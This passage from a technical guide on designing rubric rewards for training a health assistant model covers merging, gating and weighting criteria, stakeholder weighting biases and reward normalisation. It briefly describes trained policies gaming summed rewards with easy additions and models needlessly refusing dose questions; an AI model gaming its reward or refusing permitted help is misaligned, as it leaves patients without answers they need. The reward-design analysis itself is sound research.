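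This is encouraging for a developer who has dropped a minor criterion or drawn a boundary in slightly the wrong place. But a yes-or-no criterion can't represent how the value of improvements changes, and Stewart found that this was what needed the effort. The simulated preferences were also additive, so the result doesn't cover preferences that no sum can fit, such as those about warmth.

### What merging does to a criterion

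Merging looks safer than dropping because every concern is still somewhere on the list. But it can change the result in three ways.

First, the merged criterion usually gets less weight than its parts had. If eight criteria have equal weights, two of them together have 2/8, or 25%. Merging those two leaves seven criteria, and if the weights are again equal, the merged one gets 1/7, or 14%. Marttunen and colleagues warn that people who set weights by hand make a similar mistake. The developer can avoid the loss by giving the merged criterion the sum of the old weights, as a starting point for discussion.

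Second, a merged criterion is harder to score. If a response states correct facts in confusing prose, it isn't obvious how a judge should score it on "accurate and clear". The judge may fail the response because one part fails, or give it a middling score, and may not do the same each time. The developer has to specify how the parts combine.

Third, a merged criterion can hide a trade-off. Suppose a patient asks how much of a painkiller is safe to take. A cautious answer refuses to discuss doses and recommends a doctor. A candid answer gives the dose but leaves out a serious warning. The table compares two ways of merging harm avoidance and non-refusal with keeping them separate:

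| Answer | Harm avoidance | Non-refusal | Merged, average | Merged, both required | Separate, weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Candid | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Gives the dose and the warning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Separate criteria with equal weights would also give the first two answers 0.5 each, but stakeholders could see that tie and break it by changing the weights. Changing the weight on the merged criterion can't separate the two answers, so a policy could drift from refusing too much to warning too little without any change in its reward. Criteria that conflict should therefore stay separate, even if they fit naturally under a heading such as "handles risk well".

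When both parts are required, doing well on one can't make up for failing the other, as it could if they were averaged. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this kind of merging on health conversations. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on long medical rubrics. A language model then scored it on HealthBench's detailed criteria, which resemble the training rubrics, and on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which were written by physicians and weren't used in training.

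| Reward | Detailed criteria | Physicians' consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of a group required | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Groups rewritten, with conditions that void them | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| The rewritten version with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 |

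With the weighted sum, the model earned points for easy additions and often got the main decision wrong or made it hard to find. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss.

To see why, take a group of three criteria with a weight of 1 each. The policy gets the urgency of the case right 20% of the time, reminds the patient to drink water 90% of the time, and suggests a follow-up 90% of the time. In a sum, each percentage point of improvement pays the same on all three. If the group counts only when all three hold, and the three are independent, the payoff for improving one criterion is

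group weight × the probability that all the others hold

For urgency this is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43, and for the reminder it is 3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.54. The policy now gains most from improving urgency, its weakest criterion.

A version that gave partial credit for each group did about as well (36.3), so the groups don't have to be strict. None of the versions got back to 54.1, partly because the group scores are still added together, so extra material is still rewarded. The single-group version also had a weaker learning signal, because every response got the same reward in about two thirds of its sets of responses. Results also differed by subject. Grouping the original wording helped little in science, and the plain sum caused no such loss in writing.

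This supports merging criteria that stakeholders want together and would never trade for each other. "Emergencies flagged" and "no dangerous doses" are a good pair to merge, since nobody would accept a dangerous dose in return for a well-placed warning to call an ambulance.

### Should a language model do the merging?

Fu and colleagues merge almost no criteria. They have a language model write criteria in five roles, including a user, a domain expert and an educator, and delete a criterion only if its text is identical to an earlier one. They argue that using a model to merge criteria would bring its biases about what is redundant or in conflict into the rubric. They also argue that when criteria from several roles are similar, the repetition may show that the requirement is important.

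In an experiment, asking a model to consolidate the list made the rubrics less accurate at picking the better response, by 5 to 15 percentage points on one benchmark and 8 to 14.6 on another. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, fell from 65.1% to 57.1%.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because the model also had to remove conflicting criteria. Removing one side of a conflict is a much bigger change than combining two paraphrases. The argument about repetition is also weaker than it sounds, because all five roles come from the same language model, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Deleting only exact copies also treats agreement inconsistently, since a criterion shared by all five roles counts once if they word it identically but five times if they paraphrase it.

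*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* reports better results with a model that filters out overlapping criteria. With these rubrics, weighted equally, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 70.0%, compared with 55.6% without a rubric. Reducing the weight of correlated criteria raised it to 73.3%. But the method also splits broad criteria into narrower ones, and the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, so the gain may come from the added detail. Together, the two papers suggest that removing overlap can work when the process preserves distinctions, but that simply asking a model to tidy up a list is risky.

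Developers can also keep overlapping criteria and limit their effect during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores a random selection of criteria at each step so that the policy can't rely too heavily on any of them. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is independently left out 30% of the time, all three are left out together only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. The method therefore groups similar criteria and leaves out the whole group, which raises the figure to 30%. This makes the policy rely less on the repeated requirement, and nobody has to write a merged version, but the requirement still has extra weight whenever it is present.

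A model can propose which stakeholders' concerns to merge, but people should approve the mergers. The number of stakeholders who raised a concern is worth recording separately, so that people can use it openly when setting the weight.

### When a gate is better than a weight

Some requirements work badly as part of a summed score because a response can meet them without helping the user. A bare refusal promotes no brand, reveals no private information and gives no dangerous advice. If the rubric has eight equally weighted criteria, the refusal scores 3/8, or 0.38, for meeting these three. If privacy and brand promotion become gates, six scored criteria remain, and the refusal scores 1/6, or 0.17, for avoiding harm.

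Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one kind of gate in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. For questions about images, they divide criteria into essential and additional ones. They score each response with a weighted sum, but set it to zero if the response fails one essential criterion, only partly meets two, repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. Their models did better on average than models trained only on whether the final answer was right, for example 78.1 against 76.4 with one set of training data. That comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the gates contributed.

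*CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by 1 for each constraint the response meets and by 0 for each one it violates. This works for scores between 0 and 1. If scores can be negative, it backfires, because multiplying −0.5 by zero improves the score of a bad response that also breaks a rule. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a formula without this problem:

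new score = z − v × max(z, 0)

where z is the original score and v is 1 if there is a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation reduces 0.8 to 0 and leaves −0.5 unchanged. Avoiding the violation earns nothing extra, so the policy can't collect points by finding cheap ways to satisfy the rule.

A gate can also stay outside the reward. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) takes its reward from another signal and uses rubrics only to accept or reject whole groups of responses. This worked better than combining everything in one score, both on a text-revision task and on medical questions. With the combined score, the revision model stopped revising. When the rubrics were only gates, the share of rejected groups fell during training, so the policy still learned to meet them.

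A requirement is a good candidate for a gate if stakeholders agree that nothing can compensate for breaking it, most responses already meet it, and the judge can reliably detect violations. Reliability matters because, as with the minimum, one wrong verdict can remove a perfect response's entire reward.

The developer should also consider the easiest way for a policy to pass the gate. A health assistant can avoid brand names without making its answers much worse, but the easiest way to avoid dangerous doses is to never mention doses, which would deprive patients of information they need. Dangerous doses therefore stay under harm avoidance, where the criterion for non-refusal can offset the incentive to leave doses out. A gate for the most serious errors may still be worth adding if the judge can check doses against a reliable reference.

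### The finished health list

The twelve original concerns, together with the two that came up when the developer asked why they mattered, now lead to six scored criteria, two gates and one test of the policy. The reward is

R = G_privacy × G_brand × (w₁A + w₂H + w₃N + w₄C + w₅AW + w₆P)

Each G is 1 if the response passes that gate and 0 if it fails. The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure accuracy (A), harm avoidance (H), non-refusal (N), clarity (C), warmth (W) and respect for the person's choices (P). The developer still has to set the weights.

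Because the formula multiplies warmth by accuracy, a wrong answer gets no credit for being warm. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) describes a general method for scoring criteria that depend on others. The method adjusts each criterion's score for the criteria it depends on, then adds up the adjusted scores. Multiplying is simpler when only one criterion depends on another.

The product is a compromise. Unlike the earlier criterion, "tone suits the facts", it gives no points to a cold wrong answer, but it doesn't rank that answer above a warm wrong one. It also makes accuracy worth more in warm answers. If w₁ is 0.3 and w₅ is 0.1, a mistake lowers a warm answer's score by 0.4 and a cold one's by 0.3. Stakeholders should know this when they set the weights.

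Making brand promotion a gate also avoids double counting, since it was a means to truth and free choice.

A record shows what happened to each concern:

| Concern | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | Scored as accuracy | An end; doses count elsewhere |
| Doubts stated | Merged into accuracy | A guess presented as fact misleads |
| Sources cited | Evidence of accuracy, with no weight | The judge uses them to check facts |
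| Emergencies flagged | Merged into harm avoidance | A stand-in for safety that the judge can see |
| No dangerous doses | Merged into harm avoidance | Counting it under accuracy too would double it |
| No needless refusal | Scored as non-refusal | It conflicts with harm avoidance |
| Plain words | Scored as clarity | An accurate answer can still be unclear |
| Warmth | Scored only to the extent that the answer is accurate | Warmth makes wrong answers more convincing |
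| Respect for the person's choices | Scored | An end |
| No brand promotion | Gate | Easy to meet, and nothing should offset it |
| Privacy | Gate | Nothing should offset a violation |
| Equal service across groups | Test of the policy | One response can't show it |
| Safety (added later) | Covered by harm avoidance | The judge can't see what happens to the patient |
| Usable help (added later) | Covered by non-refusal and clarity | Patients need an answer they can understand |

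Marttunen and colleagues note that analysts sometimes keep an irrelevant objective in the model to show stakeholders that someone considered it. A written record of each decision can show this without affecting the score. The record should also name who raised each concern, so that the developer can go back to the people most affected by a decision. For example, the lonely patient who wanted warmth for its own sake gets less than they asked for and may want to object.

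## Setting weights that do not depend on how the list is cut

The health assistant's formula has six criteria but no weights yet. If the developer asks stakeholders for weights directly, the answers will depend partly on how the list is divided. People tend to give clarity more total weight when "plain words" and "logical order" are separate lines than when one "clarity" line covers both. Their values are the same in both cases, but training with weights from the longer list would push the policy harder towards clear writing.

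### What splitting does to a weight

Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the criteria in lists that covered the same three objectives but divided them into three, four, five or six criteria. Participants gave significantly more weight to the objectives described in more detail. This *splitting bias* appeared with several weighting techniques, but was somewhat weaker with those that infer weights from judgments about whole options. Weber and colleagues think that detail makes a concern easier to notice and recall.

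Ten years later, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen objected in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (1998) that the early experiments had drawn conclusions about individuals from group averages. For example, in a newer experiment described in Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), the group's average weight for one objective differed by more than 0.1 between two ways of weighting it, but one member gave it nearly the same weight both ways (0.77 and 0.79).

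Averaging can't create the bias by itself, because if each person's weights for the parts add up to that person's weight for the whole, the averages do too. But an average doesn't show how many people changed their weights, or whether some raised them while others lowered them.

*Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen, 2001) found that dividing a criterion can either raise or lower its weight. Its explanation is that the numbers people give mostly reflect how they rank the criteria and only partly how much more one matters than another. The analyst then divides these numbers by their total as if they measured how much each criterion matters.

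The weights also depend on which criterion a person scores first. In Pöyhönen's example, a person who starts by giving 10 points to the least important of four criteria might score them 10, 20, 40 and 70. The same person, starting with 100 points for the most important, might score them 100, 90, 80 and 70. Both sets of answers rank the criteria in the same order, but the top criterion's weight is 0.50 in the first and 0.29 in the second.

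This habit can raise or lower a criterion's weight. Suppose someone always counts up in steps of ten from the lowest-ranked criterion. Accuracy ranks first among three criteria, and then the developer splits it in two.

| List | Ratings for accuracy | Ratings for clarity and warmth | Accuracy's total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is one line | 30 | 20, 10 | 0.50 |
| Split, and both parts rank above the rest | 40, 30 | 20, 10 | 0.70 |
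| Split, and both parts rank below the rest | 20, 10 | 40, 30 | 0.30 |

The last row can happen if accuracy as a whole matters most to someone but neither half matters as much as clarity.

Using words instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem. Pöyhönen compared two scales for turning verbal judgments into ratios. People chose "strongly more important" in 22% of comparisons when it meant five times as important, and in 18% when it meant 2.33 times. They seem to have picked the words without much regard for the numbers. A developer who asks a panel to label criteria "essential" or "important" and then converts the labels to 1.0 and 0.7 is therefore choosing much of the weighting without the panel.

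Warning people about the bias helps some of them. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) told university students and people living by a Finnish lake whose water level was under discussion how to avoid it. Most of the students did, but nearly all the residents still showed the bias, and the total weight they gave a group of criteria grew in proportion to the number of criteria in it. According to *Structuring Effects in Environmental Decision Models*, the thesis behind the study, the effect was equally large whether the extra criteria were environmental or economic.

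The residents are a better guide than the students to what a developer should expect from stakeholders. Hämäläinen and Alaja observed that some of the students treated the task as an exercise in making the sums come out right.

### Headings of unequal size

One remedy is to have people group the criteria under headings, weight the headings, and then divide each heading's weight among its criteria. Adding a criterion then can't increase the heading's total. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) recommends this *hierarchical weighting* to counter the splitting bias. It also recommends asking people for ratios between criteria instead of having them distribute points.

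Hierarchical weighting has its own bias, which Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018) call the *asymmetry bias* in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*. In their example, seven criteria are equally important, but two are under heading A and five under heading B. Each criterion should get 1/7, or about 0.14, so B needs 2.5 times as much weight as A. To give the headings those weights, a person has to count the criteria under each one before comparing them. Someone who thinks all the criteria matter equally may well give both headings 0.5.

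| | Heading A (two criteria) | Heading B (five criteria) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weight of each criterion | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Weight of each if the headings are equal | 0.25 | 0.10 |

So splitting a concern into several criteria tends to increase its total weight in a flat list. When criteria are grouped under headings, each one tends to lose weight as more are added under the same heading.

Marttunen and colleagues looked for such patterns outside the laboratory in 230 sets of weights from 61 environmental and energy projects, nearly all of which had used headings. They picked 23 projects whose headings differed in size. In 71% of the 103 sets of weights from these projects, criteria under the smallest heading had more weight on average than those under the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two headings had roughly equal total weights, as in the example.

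Their figure of 85% for a related pattern covers only the 20 sets of weights in which the top criterion was under a heading that did not have the highest weight. In 17 of those, that heading was the smallest. Among all 65 sets in that analysis, the top criterion was under the smallest heading in 42, or 65%. The 85% is also partly a result of how the researchers selected the 20 sets. A criterion under a lower-weighted heading can come first only if it gets a large share of that heading's weight, which is easier when the heading has few other criteria.

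These figures also do not prove that anyone made a mistake, because nobody knows the participants' true weights. Planners may give a concern such as cost its own heading because it matters a great deal, in which case its high weight is correct.

The length of the list had a clearer effect:

| | 5 criteria or fewer | More than 15 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the highest weight | 0.40 | 0.18 |
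| Share of criteria with a weight of 0.05 or less | 3% | 71% |

Much of this is arithmetic, since the weights must add up to 1 and twenty criteria therefore average 0.05 each, but it still matters for a reward. In three projects with 17 to 27 criteria, the five to eight lowest weights together equalled the highest. With weights like these, a response that failed on the most important criterion could make up the whole loss by meeting the five to eight least important ones. Marttunen and colleagues suggest looking hard for ways to simplify any list of more than 15 criteria.

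### The pull towards equal weights

In several experiments, the average weight over a large group of people came close to 1/n, where n is the number of criteria. If that held exactly, a concern covered by three of six criteria would get half the total weight, however important people thought it was.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) proposes that people start by giving every item they are shown the same weight, then adjust too little for their real preferences. Employees of an electric utility weighted environmental and economic criteria for expanding the power system, once as a flat list and once under headings. The results were consistent with this explanation, and the researchers used each person's two sets of weights to estimate what the weights would have been without the bias toward equal weights.

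A simple formula shows how such a correction can work. For a single criterion in a list of n,

observed weight = α/n + (1 − α) × intended weight

where α is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If a concern takes up k lines, the first term becomes αk/n. Suppose someone gives clarity 0.30 when it is one of four lines, and a total of 0.40 when it takes up three of six. The equal share rose from 0.25 to 0.50 and the observed weight rose by 0.10, so α = 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. The intended weight is then (0.30 − 0.4 × 0.25)/0.6 = 0.33.

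This calculation assumes that the pull is equally strong for every criterion and in both lists. It is best to show the corrected figure to the person who gave the weights and ask whether it looks right.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list *equalising bias*, a tendency to give all objectives similar weights, among the biases that are hard to correct. But Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of it in 96 sets of weights for two to four main headings. The lowest weight averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and the lowest was more than 80% of the highest in only 5% of the sets.

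That result is consistent with Jacobi and Hobbs, because a partial pull toward equality leaves the weights visibly unequal. With α = 0.4, intended weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 become 0.55, 0.25 and 0.19. Group averages near 1/n can also arise without a pull. Suppose three people assign the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the same three criteria, and each criterion is ranked first by one person, second by another and third by the other. Every criterion then averages one third, although nobody wanted equal weights.

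### Ignoring the range

Because a weight depends on its criterion's range, it should rise when the range grows. Suppose cost has a weight of 0.2 when the options differ by €100,000, and a new option widens the gap to €500,000. If each euro matters as much as before, the full swing in cost now matters five times as much relative to the swings in the other criteria, and its weight should rise to 1.0/(1.0 + 0.8), or about 0.56. Experiments suggest that people often adjust too little, which is known as *range insensitivity*.

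The errors can be large. In a wind-farm project that Marttunen and colleagues describe, one stakeholder gave public acceptance seven times the weight of investment cost, even though acceptance varied by only one point on a ten-point scale and cost varied by €117 million. The stakeholder may have meant this, but was more likely judging which of the two matters more in general.

Range insensitivity can also produce the splitting bias. When a criterion is split in two, each half covers a smaller improvement than the whole did. People who don't reduce the weights enough to reflect this give the two halves too much total weight.

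People who aren't thinking about a criterion's range may weight it by its name. In the 2018 meta-analysis, environmental objectives got an average weight of 0.38 and economic ones 0.22. The people involved may have cared more about the environment, and few would have had to pay for the project. But some decision analysts suspect that objectives that sound moral get extra weight, especially if nobody spells out the consequences. In a rubric, "safety" could get extra weight over "clarity" for the same reason.

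Criteria that stand in for what people really care about are another risk. In an experiment on pollution control, participants gave more weight to the level of emissions than to the illness that the emissions cause. The health assistant's criteria include several such stand-ins.

### Swing weighting for the health assistant

*Swing weighting* puts the range into the question itself. For the health assistant, it would go as follows:

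1. The developer describes the worst and best level of every criterion in concrete terms. For clarity, the worst might be that most patients would misunderstand the main advice, and the best that most could follow it without help.
2. A stakeholder imagines a response at the worst level of everything and chooses the one criterion they would most like to raise to its best level. That swing gets 100 points.
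3. They choose the next swing in the same way, and so on until all six are in order.
4. They rate each swing against the first. A rating of 50 means that the improvement is worth half as much.
5. The developer divides each rating by the total.

Warmth needs a different question because it counts only to the extent that an answer is accurate. The developer should ask about the swing in warmth in a fully accurate answer, and about the swing in accuracy in a cold one. In the formula, the first swing adds exactly w₅ and the second adds exactly w₁.

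Invented ratings from one stakeholder might look like this:

| Swing from worst to best | Rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harm avoidance | 100 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy, in a cold answer | 75 | 0.30 |
| Non-refusal | 30 | 0.12 |
| Clarity | 25 | 0.10 |
| Warmth, in an accurate answer | 10 | 0.04 |
| Respect for the person's choices | 10 | 0.04 |

These ratings may still reflect little more than the order of the criteria, so the developer should test them by asking the stakeholder to choose between responses. With these weights, a response that is best on harm avoidance and worst on everything else scores 0.40, and so does one that is best on accuracy and clarity and worst on the rest. If the stakeholder clearly prefers one of them, at least one rating has to change.

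The starting point can bias answers too. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* (2025) reports an experiment with 320 people in which the analyst's starting point changed the scales people built for single criteria. Giving people a second, opposite starting point, or none at all, reduced the effect. The experiment didn't test weights, but it would be easy to ask for the ratings twice, once working down from 100 for the most valuable swing and once working up from 10 for the least valuable.

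MCDA analysts choose between a *local scale*, which runs from the worst to the best of the options being compared, and a *global scale*, which runs from the worst to the best possible outcome. A global scale is safer for a reward model. If 0 means "the worst of today's responses", its meaning changes as soon as training improves the policy, and the weights no longer fit. Fixed descriptions of the worst and best possible responses avoid this problem. But people may find it harder to judge extremes that they never see, so each description should come with an example response.

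### Asking again with a different list

Swing weighting reduces the effect of the range, but splitting a criterion can still bias the weights people give. The most direct check is to divide a criterion, ask for the ratings again and compare them with the originals. Pöyhönen recommends including such questions in real projects, where analysts seldom look for the biases.

Suppose the developer splits clarity into "plain words" and "logical order". The stakeholder rates these swings 25 and 20 and leaves the other ratings unchanged. The ratings now add up to 270, and clarity's total weight has risen from 0.10 to 45/270, or 0.17. Its weight relative to accuracy has risen from one third to three fifths.

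The developer shows the stakeholder both results and asks which is closer to what they meant. If they stand by the original 25, the developer splits those points between the two parts in proportion to the new ratings, giving about 14 and 11. If they say the single line made them forget how much a muddled structure can confuse people, the higher weight is better. Averaging the two results would keep half of whatever mistake caused the difference.

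The criterion's parts have to add up. If a response gets credit for harm avoidance only when it both avoids dangerous doses and flags emergencies, then improving one part alone earns no credit, and the ratings for the two parts needn't add up to the rating for the whole. Combining two criteria on one line is also worth testing, to see whether their joint weight shrinks.

All this takes time with each person. Pöyhönen points out that the laboratory experiments resemble surveys, because people answer on paper and nobody discusses the answers with them. A developer who sends a weighting question to thousands of users should therefore expect the full biases. She also reports that the biases shrank as people learned more about the method, though the groups were small and the experiments preliminary. A small panel working with an analyst is a better source of weights than a large survey, but a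 survey can still show how widely people's rankings of actual responses differ.

### Stated weights and effective weights

Even a carefully chosen weight doesn't settle how much a criterion affects the ranking, because the scores also have to vary. Take two criteria with weights of 0.5 whose scores are uncorrelated. The standard deviation is 0.05 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Each contributes (weight × standard deviation)² to the variance of the total:

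- first criterion: (0.5 × 0.05)² = 0.000625
- second criterion: (0.5 × 0.25)² = 0.015625

The first criterion accounts for only 4% of the variance, although both have the same stated weight. To give them equal influence, the developer would need to weight the first five times as heavily as the second.

Whether to raise the weight depends on why the first set of scores is so close together. If the responses really are about equally good on that criterion, it should have little influence, and raising its weight would magnify trivial differences.

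The other possibility is that the judge uses only a small part of the scale. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM AHP* (2026) notes that scores from language models are often skewed and bunched near the middle. Suppose a judge gives 0.7 to example responses at the worst level of clarity and 0.8 to those at the best. The stakeholders set clarity's weight for a swing from 0 to 1, so clarity has a tenth of the influence they intended. The developer can restore the intended influence by replacing each score s with (s − 0.7)/0.1. Rescaling also multiplies the judge's random errors by ten, so a judge with a better spread of scores is preferable if one is available.

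### Normalising several rewards

Training can change the effective weights again. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method, subtracts the group's average from the summed rewards, then divides by the group's standard deviation. One reward with a large scale can account for nearly all of that divisor. In an example from *CorrGRPO* (2026), a single reward made up 91.1% of the total variance. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) adds that when rewards move in opposite directions, their sum may hardly vary, and dividing by a near-zero standard deviation then turns noise into large updates.

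A popular remedy is to standardise each reward separately before adding them up, as *GDPO* (2026) does. This stops a reward from dominating because of its units. But if the weights come from swing weighting, it also removes the differences in spread that those weights depend on. Take two responses and the weights for accuracy and clarity from the table above:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
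| Accuracy (weight 0.30) | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Clarity (weight 0.10) | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| **Weighted sum** | **0.27** | **0.33** |
| Accuracy, standardised | +1 | −1 |
| Clarity, standardised | −1 | +1 |
| **Weighted sum after standardising** | **+0.20** | **−0.20** |

Standardising makes a gap of 0.02 in accuracy count as a full swing, so the barely more accurate response beats a far clearer one.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also objects that standardising each reward separately would erase the rewards' relative scale. It instead centres each reward and divides them all by one common number, which preserves their ratios. This suits stakeholder weights better, provided that every criterion already has a properly anchored scale from 0 to 1. The common divisor changes how strongly each group of responses affects the policy, but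 not the balance between criteria within a group.

Even the common divisor can do harm when the responses to a prompt are nearly equal in quality. Most of the variation in their scores may then be the judge's noise, and dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that, in one experiment with a learned reward, responses were better and more varied when the researchers subtracted the average without dividing.

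Another argument for standardising rewards separately doesn't depend on units. *BalCapRL* (2026) shows that when the rewards are added first, two responses with the same total get the same update even if one is strong where the other is weak. The researchers study image captions and want to keep that difference. For a stakeholder rubric it shouldn't matter, because the weights are supposed to express which combinations are equally good. If stakeholders do care about the difference, the additive formula is wrong and needs changing.

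### When equal weights are good enough

The best-known argument against choosing weights carefully comes from Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He compared ways of predicting a numerical outcome, such as a graduate student's grades, from several numerical indicators. Formulas with statistically fitted weights did better than expert intuition, and so did formulas with equal weights. Dawes also discusses using equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police. In an earlier talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, he reported that even random weights beat human forecasters as long as each weight had the right sign.

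*Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013) relays Daniel Kahneman's summary of the result, which is that a formula with equal weights is likely to predict new cases about as well as one with the best possible weights for the original data. One reason is that fitted weights also fit chance patterns in the sample.

Correlation between the criteria is another. Suppose two standardised criteria should have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but the developer uses 0.5 for both. How closely the resulting scores follow the intended ones depends on how the criteria are related:

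| Correlation between the two criteria | Correlation between equal-weight and intended scores |
|---|---|
| +0.6 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
| −0.6 | 0.64 |

The weights hardly matter if good responses tend to do well on every criterion. They matter most when the criteria conflict, as harm avoidance and non-refusal often do, and stakeholders argue about these same conflicts.

Equal weights also require that each indicator have some validity, that a higher value always point in the same direction, and that the scores first be put on a comparable scale, such as standard scores or ranks. Dawes also had an outcome to predict. No later result would show whether stakeholders were right to put safety above warmth, so the claim that equal weights predict just as well has no clear meaning for their values.

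Equal weights depend on how the list is cut, because each extra line about a concern adds to that concern's weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one response correctly names Paris as the capital of France, and another gets the capital wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing. The second response scores higher because the heading and the closing each count as much as the right answer.

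### What comparisons of rubric weights have found

Yang and colleagues tested several ways of weighting the same rubrics, keeping the verdict on each criterion fixed. They measured how often the weighted score picked the response that people preferred or that a benchmark's answer key marked as better. They also used some of the scores as rewards for training small models. The table gives the average of their results on six benchmarks and, for two of the trained models, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following.

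| Source of the weights | Correct choices | Qwen2.5-3B win rate | Qwen3-4B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 16.7% | 42.1% |
| Equal | 73.0% | 19.1% | 43.7% |
| A language model, asked for all weights at once | 73.2% | – | – |
| Correlations (overlapping criteria get less) | 74.7% | 20.4% | 45.8% |
| A language model, asked about one pair at a time | 75.7% | 23.5% | 46.4% |

Asking a model for all the weights at once worked barely better than using equal weights. Coarse labels like those Gunjal and colleagues use did better, at 74.5%. In the pairwise method, a model decides which of two criteria matters more for the prompt. It sees each pair in both orders, and a judgment counts only if the two answers agree. The researchers then fill a table with a fixed ratio α where one criterion is more important than the other and 1 where neither is. The weights are the table's *principal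 eigenvector*, the weights whose ratios match the table exactly if its entries are consistent and approximately if they aren't. If the judgments contradict each other too much, the model compares all the pairs again.

This method is open to the splitting bias because it records only which criterion wins. Suppose α is 3 and accuracy beats clarity, so accuracy gets a weight of 0.75 and clarity gets 0.25. If the developer splits accuracy into two equally important parts that both still beat clarity, each part gets 3/7, and accuracy's total rises to 0.86. If each part ties with clarity, the total falls to 0.67. Yang and colleagues let the model rate overlapping criteria as equal, but this doesn't reduce their combined weight. A developer who uses the method should remove duplicates first.

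Other comparisons have found smaller differences or none:

- Gunjal and colleagues saw minimal change on medical questions when they included rubric weights in training.
- *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) gives separate weights to mandatory rules and recommended principles. This was only marginally better than weighting them equally.
- *RUBAS* (2026), on the safety of AI agents, compared weights that the judge made up for each task with one fixed set chosen by the researchers. The fixed set was between 0.1 and 3.0 points better on safety and about the same on usefulness.

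Correlation between the criteria is probably part of the reason. The benchmarks also reward general quality, on which most people agree. None of these studies used weights from stakeholders or checked whether a trained model made the trade-offs stakeholders wanted, so they don't show that those weights are unimportant.

Two papers suggest that a language model's weights are a weak substitute for people's. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that the preferences a model reports depend on how the question is asked and which model answers, and it recommends checking them against real people's judgments. Uncertainty in the weights can also change decisions. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) used weights from language models to schedule outpatient appointments. In 10 of 16 comparisons,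 a method that allowed for uncertainty in the weights chose a different schedule from one that used only their averages. For emergency departments, the choice changed in 5 of 6 comparisons.

A developer can also infer weights from rankings of whole responses instead of asking for them. Gaebler and colleagues had a model rank responses and score them on each rubric item, then fitted the weights that best reproduced the rankings. The same model did the ranking and scoring in their experiments, so the weights describe that model's preferences. To get weights that describe stakeholders' preferences, the developer would use rankings from stakeholders. This approach is consistent with Weber and colleagues' finding that judgments about whole options are somewhat less prone to the splitting bias. But it can't give a reliable weight to a fault that almost never appears in the responses, and if two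 criteria nearly always rise and fall together, the developer can't tell from the data which of them people cared about. Swing weighting has neither problem, so the fitted weights are most useful as a check on the stated ones. If the two sets differ a lot, the developer can take the specific trade-off back to the panel.

Before spending more of the panel's time, the developer should check whether the remaining differences affect any ranking. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, ranked 37 models by a weighted score and then tried other weights. Equal weights gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.99 to the original, but another set lowered the correlation to 0.50. A developer who tried only equal weights would have concluded that the weighting didn't matter. For the health assistant, the developer should try the weights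 that stakeholders actually gave, including those from the differently divided list.

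## Handling disagreement between stakeholders

If the best response depends on whose weights the developer uses, the stakeholders disagree about something that matters. The disagreement may come from different beliefs about the facts or different readings of a criterion rather than from different priorities, and compromising on weights fixes neither of those problems.

### Facts, meanings and weights

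Suppose doctors want the health assistant to list every side effect of a drug, and patients want only the common ones. The doctors may believe the full list helps people take the drug more safely, while the patients believe it scares people into stopping. This is a disagreement about facts, so the developer should look for studies or run a trial.

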